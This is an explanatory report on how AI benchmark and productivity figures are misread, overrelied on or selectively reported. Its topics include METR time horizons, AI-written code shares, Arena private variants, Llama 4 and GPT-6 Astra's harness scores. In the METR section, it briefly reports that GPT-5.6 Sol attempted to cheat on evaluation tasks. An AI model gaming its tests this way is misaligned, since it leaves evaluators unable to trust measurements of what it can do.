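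A safety gain can be real even when the score correlates strongly with capability. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are better off. But the score cannot show that safety work caused the improvement, or that safety is keeping pace with the model's capabilities. The correlations also depend on the sample, which ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024. Such a wide spread of capability tends to strengthen correlations, so they could be weaker among today's leading models, which are much closer in capability.

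Ren and colleagues asked designers of new safety benchmarks to publish each benchmark's correlation with capability. Other audits have since used their work as a template, including one from 2026, described below, that looked for misplaced claims about capability. Many safety labels are still weakly grounded. In the 2026 review of 210 benchmarks, only 38% tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard.

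### The share of code written by AI

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure excludes rejected drafts. It describes how work was divided, as does the company's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its research. Readers may take the 80% figure as a measure of productivity.

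The share of changes written by AI cannot show how much a team produces. If engineers used to make 100 changes a month by hand and AI now writes 80 of the 100, its share is 80% and output hasn't changed. If the engineers still write 100 and AI adds 400, its share is also 80%, but output is five times as high.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that fell between these extremes. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of new pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

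The monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times. If people had kept writing as many as before and AI had written 90% of the total, the number would have risen tenfold. On these figures, AI wrote about 40 of the 44, and roughly 17 of those replaced pull requests that people would previously have written themselves.

Even 2.09 overstates what AI use added, because other things changed at the company over the same period. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in other developers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so this estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption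 of only 14% and 18%. Neither gain is statistically significant at the 5% level, but both methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

The extra pull requests seem to contain real work. Their median size rose from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just cutting the same work into smaller pieces. But the count left out important changes in spending and review. Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated reviews became far more common. Developers had to undo merged changes no more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence about defects that take longer to surface.

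Gains also tend to look smaller when researchers measure something closer to what customers receive. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their reviews took 91% longer. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and releases by 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. None of these figures establishes how much value AI adds, because a release may contain more improvements than it used to and customers take time to notice new software.

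### Old models presented as "AI"

Labels can also understate capability. A team may test an old model, or a newer one without its usual tools, and report that "AI" cannot do the job. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how often academic papers could mislead readers in this way. They used a language model to select 18,574 papers that evaluated named AI models on applied tasks such as diagnosis or legal work, from 112,303 candidates dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They then used Epoch's Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing.

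The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. On the same index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, a later and higher-tier model. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular models tested. When a model could use extended reasoning, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21% of full papers stated whether the researchers had switched it on.

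The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18% of the full papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could examine stated when the tests took place. For the others, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead cuts the median gap to 3.83 points, and among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, it was 3.52. In every version of the calculation, the typical paper tested a model behind the best one available, but the evidence for how far behind is much weaker. Many papers also gave the model only as "ChatGPT", without a version, and the main analysis treated these as GPT-3.5. A more careful guess based on dates lowers the median to 9.01.

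The audit didn't re-run any experiments, so it cannot show that newer models would have reversed the findings. It also found no clear difference in lag between papers with negative conclusions and papers with positive ones, which is a reason to be careful about blaming unfavourable results on obsolete models. An old model can also be the right one to test, for instance if a hospital still uses it, but the paper should then name the model in its conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about two sentences would be enough to give the exact version, the kind of capability claimed and whether reasoning was on.

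### When an imperfect proxy can track change

A developer could reply that every measure of safety or productivity is a proxy, and that even a poor one can show whether things are improving. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high will still record a warming trend correctly. In a simple model, the change in a score between two dates is:

change in score = b × change in the quality + c × change in other influences

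Here b and c are how strongly honesty and capability each affect the score. Subtracting one reading from another removes a constant error, like the thermometer's three degrees, but it removes other influences only if they stay the same. If c is 0.4 and a model's general capability rises by 25 points, its "honesty" score rises by 10 points even if its honesty doesn't change. A rising TruthfulQA score could have the same cause, because capability has been increasing too.

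Researchers can sometimes remove the other influences. He and colleagues did so by comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, which lowered the estimate from 2.09 to 1.46. But b also has to stay the same, and at the company they studied it may not have. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the mandate and 68% by the end, so a merged pull request was less likely to have been checked by a person. The relationship is also likely to change if people start working to raise the score itself.

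The developer's reply is strongest when the same team repeats a test under the same conditions over a short period. If a model refuses 98% of a fixed set of harmful requests in March and 80% after an update in April, its developer should find out what changed before releasing the update, even though the 98% score did not show that the model was safe.

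## How non-specialists read and rely on published numbers

Readers can misread a figure or rely on it too much, even when the publisher has calculated it correctly and named it well. They misread it when they believe it means something it doesn't, such as when a manager thinks a 12-hour time horizon means that an AI can work alone for 12 hours. They over-rely on it when they act on it without other evidence or any means of checking it. For example, a manager might understand the time horizon perfectly but close a department because of it without trying the AI on the department's work. A clearer footnote might correct the misreading, but it wouldn't help a manager who already understands the figure.

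*How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026) reports that technology optimists treat METR's time horizon chart as evidence that human-level AI is near, while people worried about AI safety treat it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Some chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure job losses or the likelihood of an AI takeover.

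### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The measure is meant to express test results in terms of human work, because it is often unclear what an ordinary benchmark score means in practice.

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from one-second questions to projects of up to 30 hours. Each is self-contained, and a computer can mark the result.

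METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For tasks that nobody attempted or completed, a researcher estimates the time.

The AI model attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to:

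predicted success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon.

Suppose a model has an h of four hours and a β of 0.6. The formula predicts the following:

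| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 30% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at four hours. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates, and this model's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a tenth of the headline figure. Real curves can be this shallow. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

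### What people take the figure to mean

A time horizon measures how much human labour a task would take, and a model usually finishes the task much faster than a person. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study at METR, listed the misinterpretations he often saw, including the belief that a time horizon is how long an AI can work by itself. A model also cannot build up a long horizon by repeating short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, because many people could share the work.

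Another misreading is that a manager can hand a model every task shorter than its horizon. The model in the table would fail 30% of one-hour tasks, and Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. An average also doesn't show which tasks fail. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, had uneven results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task would therefore help only in some cases.

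OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar spread. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A manager deciding what to delegate would learn more from that breakdown than from a single time horizon.

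Success also depends on how reliable the work has to be. Ho (2025) extended METR's curve for a model with a one-hour horizon in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* and found that the horizon would shrink to less than a minute at 99% success. This is a rough estimate. Kwa says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the marking. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

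Horizons also vary widely between domains. When METR applied the method to other domains, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models process images poorly. A model with a software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have a screen-based horizon of roughly 3 to 7 minutes. Ho cites an estimate that, by the same method, computers of the early 1990s would have had chess horizons of hours or days, although they could do almost none of the other tasks that take people hours.

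The figures are also based on people who are new to the job. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, because the people it times have not worked on the project before. An employee who knows the code could take much less time.

### Error bars and the measurement ceiling

When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, it put the 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous record.

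To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of its tasks and attempts, refits the curve and records how much the horizon changes. The interval is wide mainly because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models, so including or omitting a handful of them changes the horizon a lot.

In January 2026 METR re-measured Opus 4.5 with the enlarged task set and got 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Anyone still quoting 4 hours 49 minutes is using an outdated figure, though the revisions were small compared with the original interval.

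By then the best models were close to the limit of what METR could measure. If a model passes nearly every task, the data can show that its horizon is long but not how long. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people successfully on only 5 of them. Small choices therefore had large effects on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 11 hours 59 minutes in March. Excluding publicly available tasks cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on four public research tasks. METR thought those results looked legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks.

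Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, which made the slope of its curve shallower. When METR tried counting every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's record improved, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now drop more steeply. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled. A reader who knew only the 50% figure would have concluded that the model had got worse.

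On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, it found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. A reader who saw no clear new record after May could easily have thought progress had stalled, when METR had run out of suitable tasks.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from an updated evaluation with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The longer tasks let the evaluation measure higher levels of capability, and the open-ended ones tested skills that the old chart left out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described an open-ended task in which models designed new AI evaluations.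 METR's staff scored these and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How caveats get lost

In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. METR recommended the article in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) as a nuanced account of the metric and the common misunderstandings. According to Newsroom America, the magazine returned to the subject in November and blamed the complexity of the measures. A full description has to include the kind of task, the human comparison, the success rate and the interval, and few headlines have room for all four.

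Later that February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found only that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling. With the β of 0.6 used above, a model whose horizon doubles from two hours to four raises its success rate on a four-hour task from about 40% to 50%. That is useful, but few people would call the model twice as good.

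After the November update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The headline included an important caveat, that AI "still fails the judgment test". But it left out the success rate and the fact that the tasks come from a few technical fields, so a shop manager or a nurse could reasonably think it described a week of their own work.

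Writers also confuse different versions of a published result. Faisal and Newsroom America both wrote that METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling about every four months. The original, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months, and the faster rate came from later data. Faisal said the November update put the doubling time at 3.6 months, so a reader comparing that figure with the four months in these articles would have seen almost no acceleration.

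METR shares responsibility with journalists for how its results are misread. Its own summary of the 2025 study proposed measuring "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and predicted that AI would independently do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, called a post in METR's first announcement on X misleading science communication and considered this summary barely an improvement. In his view, METR measures only whether AI can sometimes complete artificial software tasks. METR has published thorough explanations of the measurement's limits, but many more people see a screenshot of the chart than read them.

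### Witkin's critique of the method

Witkin also argues that the measurements are too flawed for even a careful reader to draw conclusions from them. Later work makes it possible to check some of his objections.

One objection to METR's time horizons is that the tasks are unrealistic. They involve no other people, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the setting doesn't change by itself. METR scored the tasks in the original study for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder, and no model exceeded 30% success on the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. Models have improved a lot since that study, so the 30% is out of date, but the objection still applies when people use time horizons to predict how much office work AI can take over.

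Witkin also suspected that models had seen some of the answers in training. He estimated that about a third of the tasks in the largest group had public solutions. When METR removed the public tasks from its newer set, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, though Opus 4.6 was the exception. Leaked answers therefore don't seem to explain the overall results, but this check can't detect leaks of private tasks.

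Witkin's most serious objection concerns the people METR timed. For the largest group of tasks, the original study had 286 successful human attempts at 97 tasks, or about three each. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Witkin says this arrangement rewarded most people for going slowly. On a few problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders. If the same were true of a task that took outsiders five hours, an expert could finish it in between 17 minutes and an hour.

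Other features of the method tend to lower models' horizons. Ho thought the payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR also ignored failed attempts when it calculated times, although someone who fails after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The maintainers' speed is good evidence that horizons overstate how well models compare with experts working on familiar code, but it doesn't show that horizons overstate how well models compare with newcomers, which METR says is the right comparison.

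Witkin is also correct that METR's error bars leave out uncertainty in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and Witkin expects that intervals around the human times would be enormous. But the effect on models' horizons seems to be modest. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals around the horizons widened by only 14%. Random errors on different tasks partly cancel out, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

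### Is the trend more reliable than the points?

METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single horizon. Kwa says the most important results of the 2025 study were the doubling time and the extrapolation from it, which put a one-month horizon in 2030. If METR overstated every human time by the same factor k, every horizon would be k times too long. On a logarithmic scale, which METR's chart uses, this gives:

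log(k × h) = log(k) + log(h)

If every time horizon is multiplied by the same factor k, every point on a log scale moves up by log(k), so the slope and the doubling time stay the same. Because the horizons range from seconds to hours, a twofold or threefold error in each one matters much less for the trend than it would for a single model's horizon.

Witkin replies that the errors vary, and that METR may have overstated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, because an expert may save only a few seconds on a one-minute task but many hours on a long one. If true lengths grow only as the 0.8 power of the recorded lengths, each recorded doubling is only 0.8 of a real one, and a doubling time of four months becomes five. Kwa acknowledges a version of this problem. METR estimated the lengths of most of the longer tasks instead of timing people on them, so if those estimates are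 consistently too high or too low, it could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

The evidence so far favours METR on the general pace. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every way of treating the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although there wasn't enough data to test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. Changing the tasks had a larger effect, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131 on METR's enlarged set. Readers can be confident that horizons on these tasks are growing exponentially or faster, but the exact rate isn't settled.

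The reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the existing data and found that all of them matched it equally well. Under steady exponential growth, time horizons would reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. Under one of the faster curves, they would do so between July 2028 and March 2032. The choice of curve alone can therefore move such a forecast by about two years, and it is also unclear what a 125-year task is.

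A reliable trend on benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to other work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's internal data. It finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and OpenAI estimated the success rates itself, but they are still closer to what an employer needs to know than a longer extrapolation would be. The defence of the trend supports the claim that AI is improving quickly at software much more than it supports a decision about staffing.

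### Experiments with health report cards

Researchers have tested how the public reads quality figures, mostly in American health care. Judith Hibbard, a health policy researcher at the University of Oregon, and Ellen Peters, a psychologist who studies how people use numbers, ran several of the best-known studies.

In *Is the Informed-Choice Policy Approach Appropriate for Medicare Beneficiaries?* (Hibbard, Slovic and colleagues, 2001), 253 older people covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme, and 239 adults under 65 completed 33 tasks with tables and charts about health plans. One task was to find the plan with the lowest charge per visit. The younger group made errors on 9% of the tasks and the older group on 25%. The tasks mostly involved finding and comparing numbers on the page, which is easier than interpreting a confidence interval.

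People also have to work out whether a high number is good or bad. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007), by Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 303 adults chose between hospitals. In one, participants understood staffing information better when a higher number meant a better hospital (nurses per 100 patients) than when a lower number did (patients per nurse). People who were less comfortable with numbers benefited most from the higher-is-better version.

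Readers may also draw conclusions that a figure doesn't support. In *An Experiment Shows That a Well-Designed Report on Costs and Quality Can Help Consumers Choose High-Value Health Care*, Hibbard, Greene and colleagues (2012) showed 1,432 employees comparisons of health-care providers. A substantial minority avoided low-cost providers, and even people who paid more of their own costs tended to assume expensive care was better. Clear quality ratings next to the prices made good-value choices more likely, so a report's design can prevent some of these mistakes.

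The error rates don't transfer directly to AI. The participants made hypothetical choices about health care, and an investor reading METR's chart will often have more practice with graphs. But a time horizon is much harder to interpret than a charge per visit, and a longer one isn't clearly better or worse. It is good news for a company that wants its software written but may be bad news for an official worried about AI-assisted hacking, so someone who reads it as a general quality score will misjudge one of these cases.

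### Credit ratings and reliance written into law

Explanations can reduce misreading, but people can still rely too heavily on a figure they all understand, especially if the law requires them to use it. Credit ratings are the best-documented case. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to default.

*The Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2010) traces how American regulators came to depend on credit ratings. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating agencies' "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of the bonds they held, and created a category of approved agencies whose ratings counted. Later rules limited money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts, to highly rated debt. Investors who thought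 a rating was wrong often still had to follow it.

The rules also let banks hold less capital against highly rated mortgage securities. A bank needed about $4 million of its own capital to cover possible losses on $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million for $100 million of securities made from such loans and rated in one of the top two grades. Regulators intended the lower requirement to reflect lower risk, but it made a high rating valuable to a bank whether or not the rating was accurate.

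To create these securities, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and divided the payments into layers. If the lower layers made up 20% of the pool, investors in the top layer lost nothing until losses exceeded 20%. The top layer could look very safe even when many of the borrowers were risky, as long as they didn't all default together. When house prices fell across the United States, far more borrowers defaulted at once than the agencies had assumed in their models.

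Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006. The rating agencies began large downgrades in 2007 and were cutting ratings by the thousand by early 2008. Because many institutions had bought the same kind of security for the same regulatory reason, they lost money at the same time, and the downgrades raised capital requirements just when banks had the least capital to spare.

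Congress responded with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gave every federal agency a year to review its regulations for references to credit ratings. The agencies then had to replace those references with whatever standards of creditworthiness they considered appropriate. The regulator of national banks, for example, now requires a bank to determine for itself that a bond's issuer can meet its commitments. The bank can consult a rating but can't rely on it alone. Section 939A doesn't prevent private reliance on ratings, and a small bank may have neither the staff nor the data to do much better than the rating agency.

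Headline AI metrics could create similar problems if a law or a large buyer required a minimum score. Suppose a government bought only from companies with at least a C+ in the AI Safety Index. OpenAI would then have lost those contracts when its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, and officials would have had less reason to examine the evidence themselves. Many departments might also buy the same highly graded model and discover the same fault at the same time.

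Independence is a concern in both credit rating and AI evaluation. The companies that issued mortgage securities paid agencies to rate those securities. METR's position is different, but it depends on AI developers for access to unreleased models, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's published summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed this at the top of the page.

Credit ratings are easier to check than AI metrics, because investors eventually find out whether the borrower repaid. The rating agencies had decades of corporate defaults to learn from, though far less experience with the new mortgage securities. No event as visible as a default shows whether a model's horizon was really five hours or whether a company deserved a C+. A bad AI metric could therefore stay in use longer than a bad credit rating.

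AI metrics are also much less entrenched in law than credit ratings were. American bank regulators spent more than seventy years building credit ratings into their rules before Congress told them to take the ratings out. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. But that threshold measures computation, not capability or safety. Developers can argue that their model is an exception, and the European Commission can change the threshold.

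## Reporting only the favourable results

Readers can't allow for results that a publisher leaves out the way they can for a figure's error bars. Suppose a developer runs its new model on twenty benchmarks. The model beats its rivals on six and loses on fourteen, and the launch announcement reports only the six. An auditor who re-marks every published answer won't detect the omission, because the six reported results are accurate.

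This is selective reporting, which differs from falsifying data. If the developer had changed a score from 71 to 81, the records of that test alone would show it. To detect selective reporting, the auditor also needs a list of the tests that the developer ran but didn't publish.

### The choices open to a developer

Every developer has to choose what to report, because there are hundreds of benchmarks and each test costs money. These choices mislead readers when the developer makes them after seeing the results, or chooses differently for its own model than for its rivals' models.

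| Choice | How it can flatter a model |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Report the coding test that the model wins and omit the one it loses |
| Harness | Give the model better tools or memory than its rivals had |
| Number of attempts | Count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds |
| Rival models | Compare it with a competitor's older or cheaper model |
| Model version | Test a version tuned for the benchmark and release a different one |
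| Date | Announce a first place on the day the model reaches it, and say nothing when it drops |
| Whether to report | Publish the score only if it is good |

Allowing a model more attempts can greatly raise its score. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Both percentages are accurate. The higher one is useful to a programmer who can quickly check which of ten answers works, but not to a patient asking for medical advice.

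The harness can matter as much. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's work on certain computer tasks, where changing how testers drew out a model's abilities made more difference than changing the model version.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

Developers often finish training with several variants of a model and publish the highest score. Each observed score is the variant's true skill plus some measurement error. If ten variants have equal true skill, the one with the most favourable error gets the top score.

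Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x standard deviations, the chance that all ten are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰, and the largest error averages 1.54 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10 rating points, the winner's score exceeds its true skill by about 15 points on average.

| Variants tested | Average excess, in standard deviations | Excess if the error is 10 points |
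|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

In practice the variants also differ in skill, so picking the highest scorer usually finds a better model. If true skill and error each vary by 10 points, the highest of ten scores will be about 22 points above the group's average, with about half of that gap due to skill and half to luck.

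Errors may not be independent either. When all the variants answer the same questions, an easy set raises all their scores and doesn't help any one of them stand out. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related variants are. Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen examine how many hidden attempts there could have been before chance could explain a published lead.

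Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on a fixed set of questions. Of 394 leads of one model over the next, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one variant. Hidden selection can therefore overturn only the other three. One of these was no longer significant if the developer had tried three or more variants, while a lead of 3.01 standard errors on a later version of the leaderboard remained significant under every correction they tried.

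### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also scraped about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. The scrape found none from academic laboratories. Providers could see each variant's score without having to publish it. Private testing also gave them users' requests, which they could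 train on.

Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the intervals around the identical copies' scores overlapped, so the test showed only ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a provider that can hide the lower score benefits from that noise. Arena also said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. But it promised to state this permission explicitly in future, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear about it.

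The two sides disagreed most about the size of the benefit. The paper by Singh and colleagues reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. These results are hard to reconcile. Arena pointed out that such numbers depend on how much the simulated scores vary, which Singh and colleagues had chosen. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

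A rough calculation supports Arena's position on how much of the gain comes from luck. With 1,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points by luck alone. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 would gain about 14. Gains of this size can lift a model several places in a table where ratings are close, but a 100-point gain would require real differences between the variants.

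### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In its announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score ranked second. The version that customers could download was a different model, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2025).

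LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. The platform released more than 2,000 of the model's contests, which showed long, heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, the experimental model fell from second to fifth.

Chance differences among 27 variants could hardly explain a fall of thirty places. Meta had chosen a favourable model version, and a reader who overlooked the word "experimental" would have credited the score to the wrong product. The 32nd place is itself imprecise, because many models in that part of the table had nearly equal scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* uses other benchmarks and gives a less extreme result, ranking Maverick 15th of 101 models at the time of its release.

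Meta denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

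### What the leaderboard has changed

By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) promised to mark scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived. It also promised a public list of retired models. New votes are a good remedy for lucky scores because the luck that helped a variant win doesn't carry over to them. If a winner's first 1,000 votes overrate it by 15 points, adding 2,000 new votes reduces the overrating to about 5 points on average.

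The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem more directly. A developer can now have a score listed shortly before a model's general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or withhold the score.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a provider could test at once, perhaps to three. Under Arena's later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a provider can still test multiple private variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares their results only with that provider. Readers therefore can't tell how many attempts preceded a high score.

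### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs AI tests, published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

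ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use memory features built by its developer. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condense long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work.

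| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score comes from the best of six settings. The choice of setting hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, where every setting scored above 96%, but with the Standard harness the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

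ARC Prize put both figures in the first line of its results and recommended the Standard harness for comparing companies. In its launch announcement, OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% figure and said that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling.

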